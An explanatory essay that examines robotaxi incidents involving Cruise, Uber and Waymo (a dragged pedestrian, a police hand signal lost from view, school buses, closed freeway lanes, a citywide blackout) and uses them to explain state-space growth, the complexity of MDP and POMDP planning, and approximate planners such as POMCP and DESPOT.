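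A planner that used a belief could have done better with the same poor sensor data, so perception does not explain the whole case. Suppose the planner assigns invented penalties of 1 for blocking a lane and 1,000 for dragging a person. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the probability of a person under the car is below 0.1%. The software had classified an object as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, so a probability that low would have been unjustified. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

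The software also missed a chance to respond nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it was not designed to consider collisions between other road users. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing how impractical it was to track a pedestrian through such an impact.

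Whether this scenario was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Cars very rarely throw a pedestrian into the path of another car, but it is not so rare for a pedestrian to be stranded in the next lane. Koopman points out that this pedestrian might equally have seen the Nissan coming and run back in front of the Cruise car. Slowing down would have helped whether she was thrown or ran, so the designers could have prepared for this scenario without anticipating that another car would hit her.

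### An officer out of sight

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

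This resembles the case of the construction worker's sign, except that here the software recognised the signal correctly. The car moved while the instruction was still in force. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports Waymo's analysis that the system did not adequately maintain an instruction while the person who gave it was temporarily out of view. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause. It finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall of all 4,488 of them later that month.

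A decision model with this fault breaks the Markov assumption because its state includes only what the sensors currently detect, and so omits the officer's last instruction. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco lost information in a similar way. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and Cruise's lost a pedestrian it had begun to track 38 seconds before the impact. To handle these cases, the designers needed to keep information for longer, which would have required a larger model, but they did not need to anticipate stranger situations.

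### School buses and closed lanes

Some failures involve situations that the designers had provided for, but in the wrong order of priority. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

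Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Using these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on to clear the path. The rule about not holding up buses had not caused this behaviour before the update. A designer who tested it earlier alongside the rule about stopping for school buses might have found nothing wrong, because the conflict depended on the new prediction method.

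Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, and Waymo reported no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying still for the bus. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry because most of the known incidents came after the remedy date. The fix may have been incomplete, or the cars may pass school buses for more than one reason. In the incident that prompted the first federal investigation, according to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, a car came out of a side street and crossed in front of the bus.

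In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes such entries to software that was "inappropriately prioritizing" other dangers on the freeway, "and/or" did not recognise the road works. The report therefore does not establish whether the decision software, perception or both were at fault. Waymo's remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one.

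Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June. AutoSpies counts eight further incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall on 20 November. Lane closures are a familiar hazard to highway designers, so the problem was not that everyone had overlooked them. One of the autumn cases involved a less common situation, a rolling roadblock, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get round it and briefly used the shoulder.

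Flooding led to another recall. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded, impassable stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect, which affected up to 3,791 vehicles, as software that may let a car slow and then drive into standing water. Slowing suggests that the car had detected something wrong. If so, a "flooded road" state would not have been enough. The designers also had to decide what the car should do when it cannot tell how deep the water is, since slowing down and driving on is reasonable for a puddle but not for a flood.

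### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 is different because the cars' rule for the situation was correct. The power failure affected 130,000 customers at one point (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went out across a third of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped or pulled over with their hazard lights flashing, and some of them blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until the following evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

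Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car at a dark signal sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

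Waits can grow suddenly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait very little. If requests rise to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes, even though the cars behave as before and the intersections are no harder.

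In a Fortune article (2025), Koopman saw Waymo's response to the blackout as a failure of operational management. That fits Waymo's account, since the company needed either more people to answer or an earlier decision to take cars off the road. Waymo ordered the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that after the company's wrong response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that it could handle an earthquake.

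The decision software may still have been partly at fault. Asking for confirmation is an action, like edging forward for a better view, and its value depends on how long the answer takes. A rule for asking that assumed a quick reply would work on an ordinary day but not in a blackout. A scholar at Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to undo if the operator treats each car as independent. A model of one car at one dark intersection has no state for a street full of cars all waiting for the same people. Waymo's response included a software update, which it said would let the cars cross such intersections "more decisively".

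### Single failures and crash rates

Waymo's own comparison, over 271 million driverless miles, suggests that its robotaxis crash less often than people do. Even if the true difference is smaller than Waymo calculates, a fleet that drives this far can make a few bad decisions and still have a low crash rate, so these cases don't show that robotaxis crash more than people do.

Most of the Waymo cases would barely affect such a rate, because the company reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed lanes in autumn 2026, and one from the hand signals. Its human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so the comparison is little help in judging how the cars behave at freeway road works.

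The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose a child steps out in front of the passing car in one of every 200 illegal passes of a school bus, another invented figure. The chance of this happening at least once in 12 passes is only about 6%. A crash would therefore be unlikely in a dozen violations, but regulators would not want to wait for one before stopping the cars from passing school buses.

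A crash rate also can't show whether a car made the right decision on a particular occasion. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, it noted that the crash happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who sees all this can slow down before any child appears. An average over 271 million miles can't show whether the Waymo car had slowed enough.

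### Where the public record is thin

None of these companies has published the decision model that its cars used. NTSB's account of Tempe is the most detailed, because Uber gave investigators the recorded data and explained how the software assigned goals. The engineering analysis for Cruise is partly redacted, and the law firm whose report Cruise (2024) released left the question of the cars' safety to people with engineering expertise. The account of each Waymo recall is a few paragraphs long and comes mostly from Waymo.

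Outsiders often have to infer how far a case bears on hand-built models. When Waymo writes that a car "prioritized" one hazard over another, the cause could be a ranking that engineers wrote, rewards that produced the ranking indirectly, or a learned component for which nobody specified a ranking. The Cruise car used machine learning to predict that the woman would be out of its lane in time. The Tempe crash is the strongest evidence about hand-built models because the NTSB describes the missing goal as a design choice, but unstable perception also played a large part in that crash.

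Hindsight makes it harder to judge what the designers could have foreseen. Once investigators know which facts mattered in a crash, a sequence such as the one in San Francisco can look like something any careful engineer would have listed, even though it was one of a great many that Cruise's staff could have worried about beforehand. Uber's training records are unusually good evidence because they date from before its crash.

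The reports also lack the data needed to calculate how often the cars fail in a given situation. For the school buses, there are 12 citations but no count of the stopped buses the cars met. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the company left those figures out of its filing. For the blackout, Waymo gave the number of dark signals its cars crossed but not the number where they got stuck, and it published the first figure only after the cars had blocked streets. Nobody files a report when a single traffic light fails on an ordinary day and a robotaxi stops, waits its turn and crosses.

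## How large a complete model becomes and what exact planning costs

Several of the robotaxi failures involved things that were harmless separately, such as a stopped school bus and a rule about not holding up buses. Putting everything into a single model and having the planner work out every combination would help only if the planner could solve that model. The model's size depends mostly on how many things it allows to happen at once.

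### From 40 states to 123 billion

Svegliato and colleagues calculated how large a merged model would be for their self-driving car. Their route-planning model has one state for each intersection, and each kind of obstacle has its own copy of the 40-state model described earlier. A merged model needs a state for every combination of intersection and obstacle-model states, which gives |*S*| × 40ⁿ states, where |*S*| is the number of intersections and *n* is the number of obstacle models. With 30 intersections, that is 1.92 million states for three kinds of obstacle and about 123 billion for six.

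Now suppose the car never meets more than one obstacle at a time. At each intersection, the model needs one state for a clear road and 40 for each kind of obstacle, so *n* kinds require 30 × (1 + 40*n*) states in total. This gives 3,630 states for three kinds and 7,230 for six. Designers could also allow any two obstacles together but never three. Each pair of kinds then adds 40 × 40 = 1,600 states per intersection.

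| Kinds of obstacle | One at a time | At most two at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,630 | 147,630 | 1.92 million |
| 6 | 7,230 | 727,230 | 123 billion |
| 10 | 12,030 | 2.17 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 120,030 | 238 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁶¹ |

A model can cover a long list of scenarios without becoming too large, as long as they occur one at a time. The number of states explodes when scenarios can occur together, so a hundred kinds of obstacle that occur one at a time need fewer states than three kinds that can occur in pairs.

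The figure of 40ⁿ is also too high for obstacles in the same place. Each copy of the obstacle model has its own left lane, right lane and car position, but a car behind a parked van and a dog has only one left lane to watch. If the obstacles share these factors, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations of position and lanes, and each obstacle adds only a yes-or-no factor for whether it is blocking the way. The total is 30 × 20 × 2ⁿ, which is 4,800 states for three kinds and 38,400 for six. This version no longer records which obstacle the car is passing, which the designers might have to restore. The growth is still exponential, and a hundred kinds would need about 8 × 10³² states, but a careful designer can include many more kinds than the original count suggests.

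### When designers can leave combinations out

The assumption of one obstacle at a time is least believable for the long lists that a complete model would need, because combinations become more common as the list grows. Suppose each of six kinds of obstacle is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are then present together about 0.15% of the time, or five seconds in each hour of driving, and this rarity is the simplest reason to ignore combinations. With a hundred kinds, each still present 1% of the time, two or more are present together 26% of the time.

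Obstacles aren't independent either. Road works bring closed lanes, parked trucks, workers on foot and someone directing traffic by hand to the same stretch of road. A designer who multiplied their separate probabilities would conclude that they almost never occur together.

Combinations can also be harmless because the parts don't affect each other. A planner can split a joint model into separate models without any loss if each part changes independently of the others, the total reward is the sum of the parts' rewards, and each part has its own action. Two robots in separate warehouse aisles nearly meet these conditions. A single car fails the last one whenever two obstacles need attention at once, because it can't pass one obstacle while waiting for the other, even if those are the best actions for each.

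Designers could add a rule that the more cautious action takes priority, but it isn't always clear which action that is. The rule works well for a dog beside a parked car, where the autonomous car waits until the dog has gone and then passes. Waymo's cars, however, moved on from stopped school buses to get out of the way, which is normally considerate when dealing with a priority vehicle.

Svegliato and colleagues assume that their system faces only one exception at a time. Its top-level model has four values for the exception (none, static, dynamic or erratic obstacle) and four for how long the car has waited, which makes 16 states. They leave simultaneous, interacting exceptions to future work. Because their system omits the combinations that make the merged model large, it solves a smaller problem rather than the same problem with less computation.

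Covering pairs of obstacles is a reasonable compromise, at 238 million states for a hundred kinds of obstacle. But accidents can involve more than two obstacles, as the Cruise crash did with oncoming traffic, a pedestrian and a second car. Adding every group of three would bring the total to about 310 billion states.

### Solving the model when the state is visible

Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP. The planner computes the best action in every state when one decision remains, uses the results to do the same for two remaining decisions, and so on. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep.

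Suppose a car is stuck behind a garbage truck. Each step of waiting has a reward of −1, and the truck leaves with probability 0.2. The car can also turn round and take a detour, which has a reward of −4 and always works. The first sweep covers one decision, so waiting is worth −1 and looks like the better choice. The second sweep includes the 80% chance that the truck is still there, and gives −1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8. The third gives −2.44. After seven sweeps, waiting is worth −3.95, still slightly better than the detour. The eighth sweep gives −4.16, and the policy changes to the detour.

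In each sweep, the planner does this calculation for every state and action, summing over every possible next state. With *N* states and *M* actions, that takes about *M* × *N*² multiplications. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first published 1995) gives a count of the same order for the equivalent step of policy iteration, a related method. If an action can lead to only *b* states, the number of multiplications falls to about *M* × *N* × *b*.

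The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ. If a planner ignores all rewards after the first *k* steps, the total changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^k \max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

where max|*r*| is the size of the largest reward or penalty. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this bound for a more general kind of model. With γ = 0.95, the bound falls to 1% of its starting value after 90 sweeps, and with γ = 0.99 after 459. The planner can also watch how much the values change. Zhang and Liu, in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, cite a theorem that if no value changes by more than ε in a sweep, the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.38.

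These formulas give a rough estimate of the computation the merged model needs. Suppose there are five actions, and that for each obstacle the two lanes and the blocking factor can each change or stay as they are. Each obstacle then has 8 possible outcomes, so three obstacles have 512. One sweep over 1.92 million states takes 1.92 million × 5 × 512, or about 4.9 billion multiplications. A processor that does a billion a second needs about five seconds for one sweep and a little over seven minutes for 90.

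With six kinds of obstacle, the number of outcomes rises to 8⁶ = 262,144, and a single sweep would take the same processor about five years. Storing one number for each state would require nearly a terabyte.

If the car's state were always known, a planner could solve a model with 1.92 million states in a few hours. The argument that the merged model is intractable therefore depends heavily on uncertainty about that state.

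More processors can speed up each sweep, because the planner can update every state separately, but the sweeps still have to follow one another. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that solving MDPs is P-complete. A planner can therefore solve them in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input), but a very fast parallel method for MDPs would yield one for every other problem solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers think unlikely. The paper also showed that very fast parallel methods exist when every action has only one possible outcome.

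### Polynomial in what?

Littman and colleagues show that linear programming solves any MDP in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the probabilities. But designers specify state factors rather than individual states, and *k* yes-or-no factors produce 2ᵏ states. An algorithm that takes *N*² steps for *N* states therefore takes 4ᵏ steps. A computer ten times faster can handle fewer than two more factors in the same time.

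Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sandcastle to show the difference between flat and compact descriptions of a model. The example has two yes-or-no factors, whether the moat exists and whether the castle does, which give four states. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold back the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. A flat description lists, for each action, the probability of going from every state to every other state. A compact description has a small decision tree for each factor, which gives the probability that the factor is true after the action.

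For a small model, the choice between a flat table and a compact description hardly matters. With 30 binary factors, the flat table for each action has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ entries, while the compact description has 30 trees. Designers can therefore specify models whose full tables would be far too large to list.

In the worst case, the planner gains nothing from the shorter description. The same paper reports that for compactly written models in which the system always knows its state, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability is EXP-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, and theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for EXP-complete problems. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer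 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems also need exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

The plan itself can also be too large to write down. A policy that gives an action for each of a billion states is a list of a billion actions, unless it follows a simple pattern. So the paper also considers plans that are short enough to write. The simplest is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores everything the system sees along the way. Even then, the planner has to sum over exponentially many possible states to find the probability that a given sequence succeeds, and finding a good sequence is harder still.

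### Why hidden states are worse

A policy for a POMDP assigns actions to beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs, so a planner can't list an action for each. Exact planners instead use policy trees. As Zhang and Liu describe them, each tree specifies an action to take now and, for every observation that could follow, another tree with one decision fewer.

Every tree has an expected total reward for each state the car might be in, and these rewards form a vector with one entry per state. The planner computes a tree's value at a particular belief by averaging the entries, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each state. The best tree at that belief has the highest average.

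In the earlier example of a tall van, the left lane may be open or closed, so each vector needs two entries. To keep the count small, suppose the car can only edge or pass, and the sensors report "clear" or "not clear". With one decision left, there are two trees. Passing is worth 10 if the lane is open and −200 if closed, and edging is worth −1 in either case.

With two decisions left, there are 2 × 2² = 8 trees, since the car has two choices now and two more after each possible report. Passing ends the example, so the four trees that begin with it all have the values 10 and −200. The other four begin with edging:

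| What the car does after edging | Value if the lane is open now | Value if it is closed now |
|---|---|---|
| Edges again, whatever the report | −2 | −2 |
| Passes on "clear", otherwise edges | 3.93 | −13.29 |
| Passes on "not clear", otherwise edges | −17.93 | −126.71 |
| Passes, whatever the report | −12 | −138 |

The last two plans are worse than edging twice whether the lane is open or closed, so no belief makes either of them best and the planner can prune them. Three different plans remain. Edging twice is best when the car's belief that the lane is open is below about 66%, and passing at once is best when that belief is above about 97%. In between, the car should edge once and then pass if the report is "clear".

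Before pruning, the number of vectors follows a simple rule. Let Γ be the set of vectors for one decision fewer. For each of the |*A*| actions, the planner has to choose a vector from Γ for every one of the |Ω| observations, so the new set has at most

$$|A| \times |\Gamma|^{|\Omega|}$$

vectors. With five actions and four observations, the number grows like this:

| Decisions ahead | Vectors before pruning |
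|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3,125 |
| 3 | about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | about 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ |

The number of states determines the length of each vector, although it doesn't appear in the formula. In the merged model with 1.92 million states, a vector takes about 15 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry. All 3,125 vectors for two decisions would take 48 gigabytes, which a large computer could hold. The vectors for three decisions would take more than seven billion terabytes.

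Instead of planning offline, a system can plan online by following every sequence of actions and observations from the current belief, with 5 × 4 = 20 branches at each decision. There are 8,000 sequences for three decisions, 3.2 million for five, and about 10 trillion for ten, which might cover only ten seconds of driving. Sampling planners follow only some of the branches, so their answers are approximate.

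### A fixed number of decisions

An exact search takes a long time but needs little memory. The planner can follow one sequence to the end, add the result to a running total, then go back and try the next, so it never has to hold more than one sequence at once. This is roughly why polynomial memory is enough for the finite-horizon problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is also at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial memory, so it is PSPACE-complete. Their result applies to deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward in a POMDP that lists every state separately and has a finite horizon no longer than the model's description. The problem is hard even when the list of states isn't exponentially long, so a designer who found a way to avoid 40ⁿ would still face this difficulty.

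Writing out the best policy is a different task from deciding whether a good enough one exists. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that the optimal policy cannot be computed in polynomial time if the controller lacks complete information about the state or if the system is described very succinctly.

Restricting the planner to small policies makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is complete for the class NP^PP. A computer could solve problems in this class quickly if it could guess the right policy and had a fast way to add up the probabilities needed to check it. No known computer can do either in general. The best small policy can also perform worse for the car than the best policy of any size.

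### No fixed end

A delivery robot or a robotaxi has no obvious last decision, so designers often use an infinite horizon. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that planning is then undecidable. No algorithm, however fast the computer, can correctly determine for every infinite-horizon POMDP and every target whether some policy achieves that target. The result covers discounted and undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, and the avoidance of bad states. It also applies to tasks that will eventually end but have no known limit on their length.

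Undecidability matters much less for practical planning when rewards are discounted. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. With discounting, distant rewards add little to the total, so a planner can get as close as needed to the best value by looking only a finite number of steps ahead. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* explains that when the best value exceeds a target, a program that keeps improving its estimate will eventually confirm it, but when the two are exactly equal, the program can run forever without an answer. A designer who is content to be within 0.01 of the optimum doesn't need to tell these cases apart.

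Cutting off the horizon still leaves too much computation. In the van example, the largest penalty is 200. With γ = 0.95, the bound on what the planner ignores starts at 200/0.05 = 4,000 and falls below 1 after 162 decisions. At 20 branches per decision, an exhaustive search to that depth would follow more than 10²¹⁰ sequences, which no computer could finish.

Without discounting, even a rough answer can be impossible to compute. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) discuss the highest probability with which a policy can ever reach a set of target states. No algorithm can approximate this probability to within 1/3 for every POMDP, or even reliably distinguish models where it is above 2/3 from models where it is below 1/3.

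Some undiscounted questions are easier. Fijalkow and colleagues note that, for any POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of staying out of a set of bad states forever, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know about collisions. They also mention a method with guaranteed convergence for tasks in which each step has a positive cost and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. Svegliato and colleagues' obstacle model has this form, with a cost of one per step, so the result about reaching a target wouldn't automatically apply to a version with hidden states.

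Fijalkow and colleagues introduce a class of POMDPs for which an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a target. In these models, once the system knows its current state, it never loses track again, because the action and the next observation determine the next state. A model belongs to this class if, for example, the car can see everything except whether the vehicle ahead has broken down or is only making a delivery, and this doesn't change while the car watches. The tall van example doesn't belong, because the hidden lane can close again after the car has seen that it is open.

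*Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) describes a class of models without observations in which an algorithm can approximate the best value, but no algorithm can always compute it exactly.

Designers can also limit what the policy remembers. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers stationary policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone. Deciding whether a good enough stationary policy exists is NP-complete, even over an infinite horizon. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem, though it is still hard in the worst case. The drawback is that a policy that reacts only to what the sensors detect now would repeat the Waymo car's mistake, moving off every time traffic hid the police officer.

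### Are these only worst cases?

A worst-case result shows that some models of a given size are very hard to solve, and theorists often construct those models to prove the result. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe one made of a chain of *N* states. A simple form of policy iteration, which changes the action in only one state at a time, goes through 2^(*N*/2 − 2) policies before it finds the best one, even though the starting policy differs from the best one in a single state. For a chain of 40 states, that is 262,144 policies. If the planner improves all the states at once, policy iteration takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor.

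Ordinary driving is probably easier than the worst case, because nobody designs roads to be hard for planners. In the van example, pruning reduced eight trees to three. Zhang and Liu report that most earlier methods for solving POMDPs relied on pruning, and they call their exact algorithm significantly more efficient than all previous ones. Even so, their paper mainly proposes an approximate method. Pruning can only remove plans that are never best, and Fijalkow and colleagues point out that a POMDP can still have exponentially many plans that are best for some belief.

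The car's beliefs are also simpler in practice than the theory allows. Zhang and Liu observe that a robot often has a good idea of where it is, and that an action usually takes it to one of a few nearby states. In the tall-van example, 38 of the 40 states had probability zero. A planner that starts from a known belief can skip any beliefs the car can never reach. In models where both actions and sensors are perfectly predictable, only finitely many beliefs are possible. The planner can then treat the POMDP as an MDP, though the MDP may be exponentially large.

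Boutilier and colleagues emphasise a different way to reduce computation, which is to use structure in the model. If the obstacle is no longer in the way, for example, the car should drive on whether the side lanes are open or closed, so one calculation can cover all four combinations of lanes. When many factors are irrelevant in this way, the planner can solve a model exactly without visiting each state, and can merge still more states if it accepts some error. But if the best action at the roadworks depends on the lanes, the workers, the hand signals and the traffic behind, the planner has to consider them together.

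For these reasons, there is no single number of states at which exact planning stops working. An MDP is a POMDP in which every observation reveals the state. By the rough calculation above, a planner could solve an MDP with 1.92 million states in minutes, but a far smaller model with unreliable sensors can be harder to solve. Fijalkow and colleagues list point-based value iteration and heuristic search value iteration among the most successful POMDP algorithms in practice. Both compute approximate solutions with bounds on the error.

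Worst cases still matter for the argument about hand-built models because its conclusion is about what a planner can guarantee. A planner that finishes quickly on most days can't guarantee a good action when it doesn't finish, and that is more likely to happen on a crowded street with several things going wrong than on an empty road.

Svegliato and colleagues' claim that the merged model is intractable is harder to judge. It is very plausible for exact planning, because the number of vectors grows so quickly. But the approximate solver they cite dates from 2003, and they don't report running it or any newer solver on the 1.92 million states.

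## Approximate planning under a real-time deadline

Many approximate planners can choose an action without visiting every state, which would be infeasible in a model with 123 billion states. They use a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and samples a next state and reward according to the model's probabilities. Designers can write a simulator for six kinds of obstacle as six short routines that run side by side, no matter how many combinations of states the routines can produce. If a planner can find a good action this way in a fraction of a second, the size of the complete model matters much less than it would for a planner that had to visit every state.

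### Sparse sampling

In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described a planner of this kind for MDPs, which they called sparse sampling. From the current state, the planner runs the simulator *C* times for each action and collects the next states. It does the same from each of those states, and continues until it has looked *H* decisions ahead. Then it works backwards. The estimated value of an action is the average over its *C* samples, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The number of simulator runs is about

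$$(|A| \times C)^H$$

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. *C* and *H* depend on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the accuracy the designer wants. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the horizon. With 5 actions and 20 samples of each, looking three decisions ahead takes about a million runs, and looking eight ahead takes about 10¹⁶. A computer that does a million runs a second would need about one second for three decisions and more than 300 years for eight.

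Kearns and his co-authors also proved that a planner with access only to a simulator cannot always avoid this growth. Their proof uses a model with two choices at every turn and a reward at the end of just one sequence of choices, with no earlier sign of where the reward is. With 20 turns there are about a million sequences, and the planner has to try a large share of them. Driving is usually easier, because the effects of a bad lane change start to show within a second or two. But the result means that although sampling avoids computation that grows exponentially with the number of state factors, its own computation can grow exponentially with the number of decisions ahead.

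### POMCP

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones, and it assumes that the system knows its state. David Silver and Joel Veness dealt with both problems in 2010 with POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). It stores the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. If 600 of 1,000 particles have the left lane open, the belief that it is open is 0.6. POMCP then builds a search tree from thousands of simulations, each of which goes like this:

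1. The planner picks a particle at random and treats it as the true state.
2. It chooses the action with the highest score, which is the action's average total reward so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
3. The simulator returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The planner follows the branch for that action and observation, and chooses again.
4. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and finishes the simulation with a quick default policy, such as random actions.
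5. It uses the rewards it collected to update the average of every action it chose along the way.

The bonus in step 2 is *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of simulations that have reached this point, *n* is the number that chose this action there, and *c* is a constant the designer sets. An action that did badly in its first few simulations is therefore tried again as *N* grows. When time runs out, the system takes the action with the best average. It then receives a real observation, keeps only the matching branch of the tree, and uses the particles that reached that branch as its new belief.

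Silver and Veness tested POMCP on versions of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, and it played both well. These results are strong evidence that a large number of states does not by itself make planning impractical. However, the planner could simulate both games exactly from their rules, which is not possible for driving.

POMCP may also take a very long time to find the best plan if that plan begins with an action that usually turns out badly. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos proved in 2007 that, in the worst case, the selection rule in step 2 can need far more simulations than an exhaustive search. And if the real observation matches none of the simulated ones, POMCP has no particles left to represent its belief. Silver and Veness add slightly altered particles to prevent this, but these are still limited to states that the model can represent.

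### DESPOT

DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) limits the number of futures instead. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, describe a parallel version called HyP-DESPOT. The planner first samples *K* futures, each consisting of a starting state from the belief and a list of random numbers, one for every step ahead. These numbers determine in advance how every chance event turns out, so a given sequence of actions has only one outcome in each future. For example, an open lane in the van example stays open with probability 0.9. If the number for the next step is 0.93, the lane closes in that future.

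The tree branches on every action but includes only the observations that occur in at least one sampled future. A full belief tree branches on every action and every observation, so it grows as (|*A*| × |*Ω*|)ᴴ. DESPOT's tree grows as |*A*|ᴴ × *K*. With 5 actions, 10 observations and 500 sampled futures, the difference is large:

| Decisions ahead | Full belief tree | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 million | 312,500 |
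| 8 | about 3.9 × 10¹³ | about 2 × 10⁸ |
| 12 | about 2.4 × 10²⁰ | about 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

Even 200 million branches are too many to build several times a second, so the planner searches the most useful parts first. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value at each point in the tree. The pessimistic estimate comes from simulating a simple policy, and the optimistic one comes from a formula the designers supply. Starting from the current belief, the planner follows the action with the highest optimistic estimate, then the observation where the two estimates are furthest apart. At the edge of the tree, it adds new branches, estimates their values, and uses the results to update the estimates higher up. It repeats this until time runs out or the two estimates for the current belief are nearly equal.

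DESPOT comes with a guarantee that, with high probability, its policy's value falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving the error takes four times as many futures. The guarantee is tighter when some simple policy is close to optimal. But Cai and Hsu state it for a search that has run until the two estimates meet, with no limit on planning time. If a car has to stop the search after a third of a second, the action it has found may be good, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

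### Hard and easy cases for approximation

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one for every finite-horizon POMDP, unless P equals PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. So even accepting a policy half as good as the best one doesn't make planning easy in the worst case.

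The result depends on letting the horizon grow with the model. If a designer fixes the horizon at four decisions, a planner can search every sequence in polynomial time, but it ignores everything that happens afterwards.

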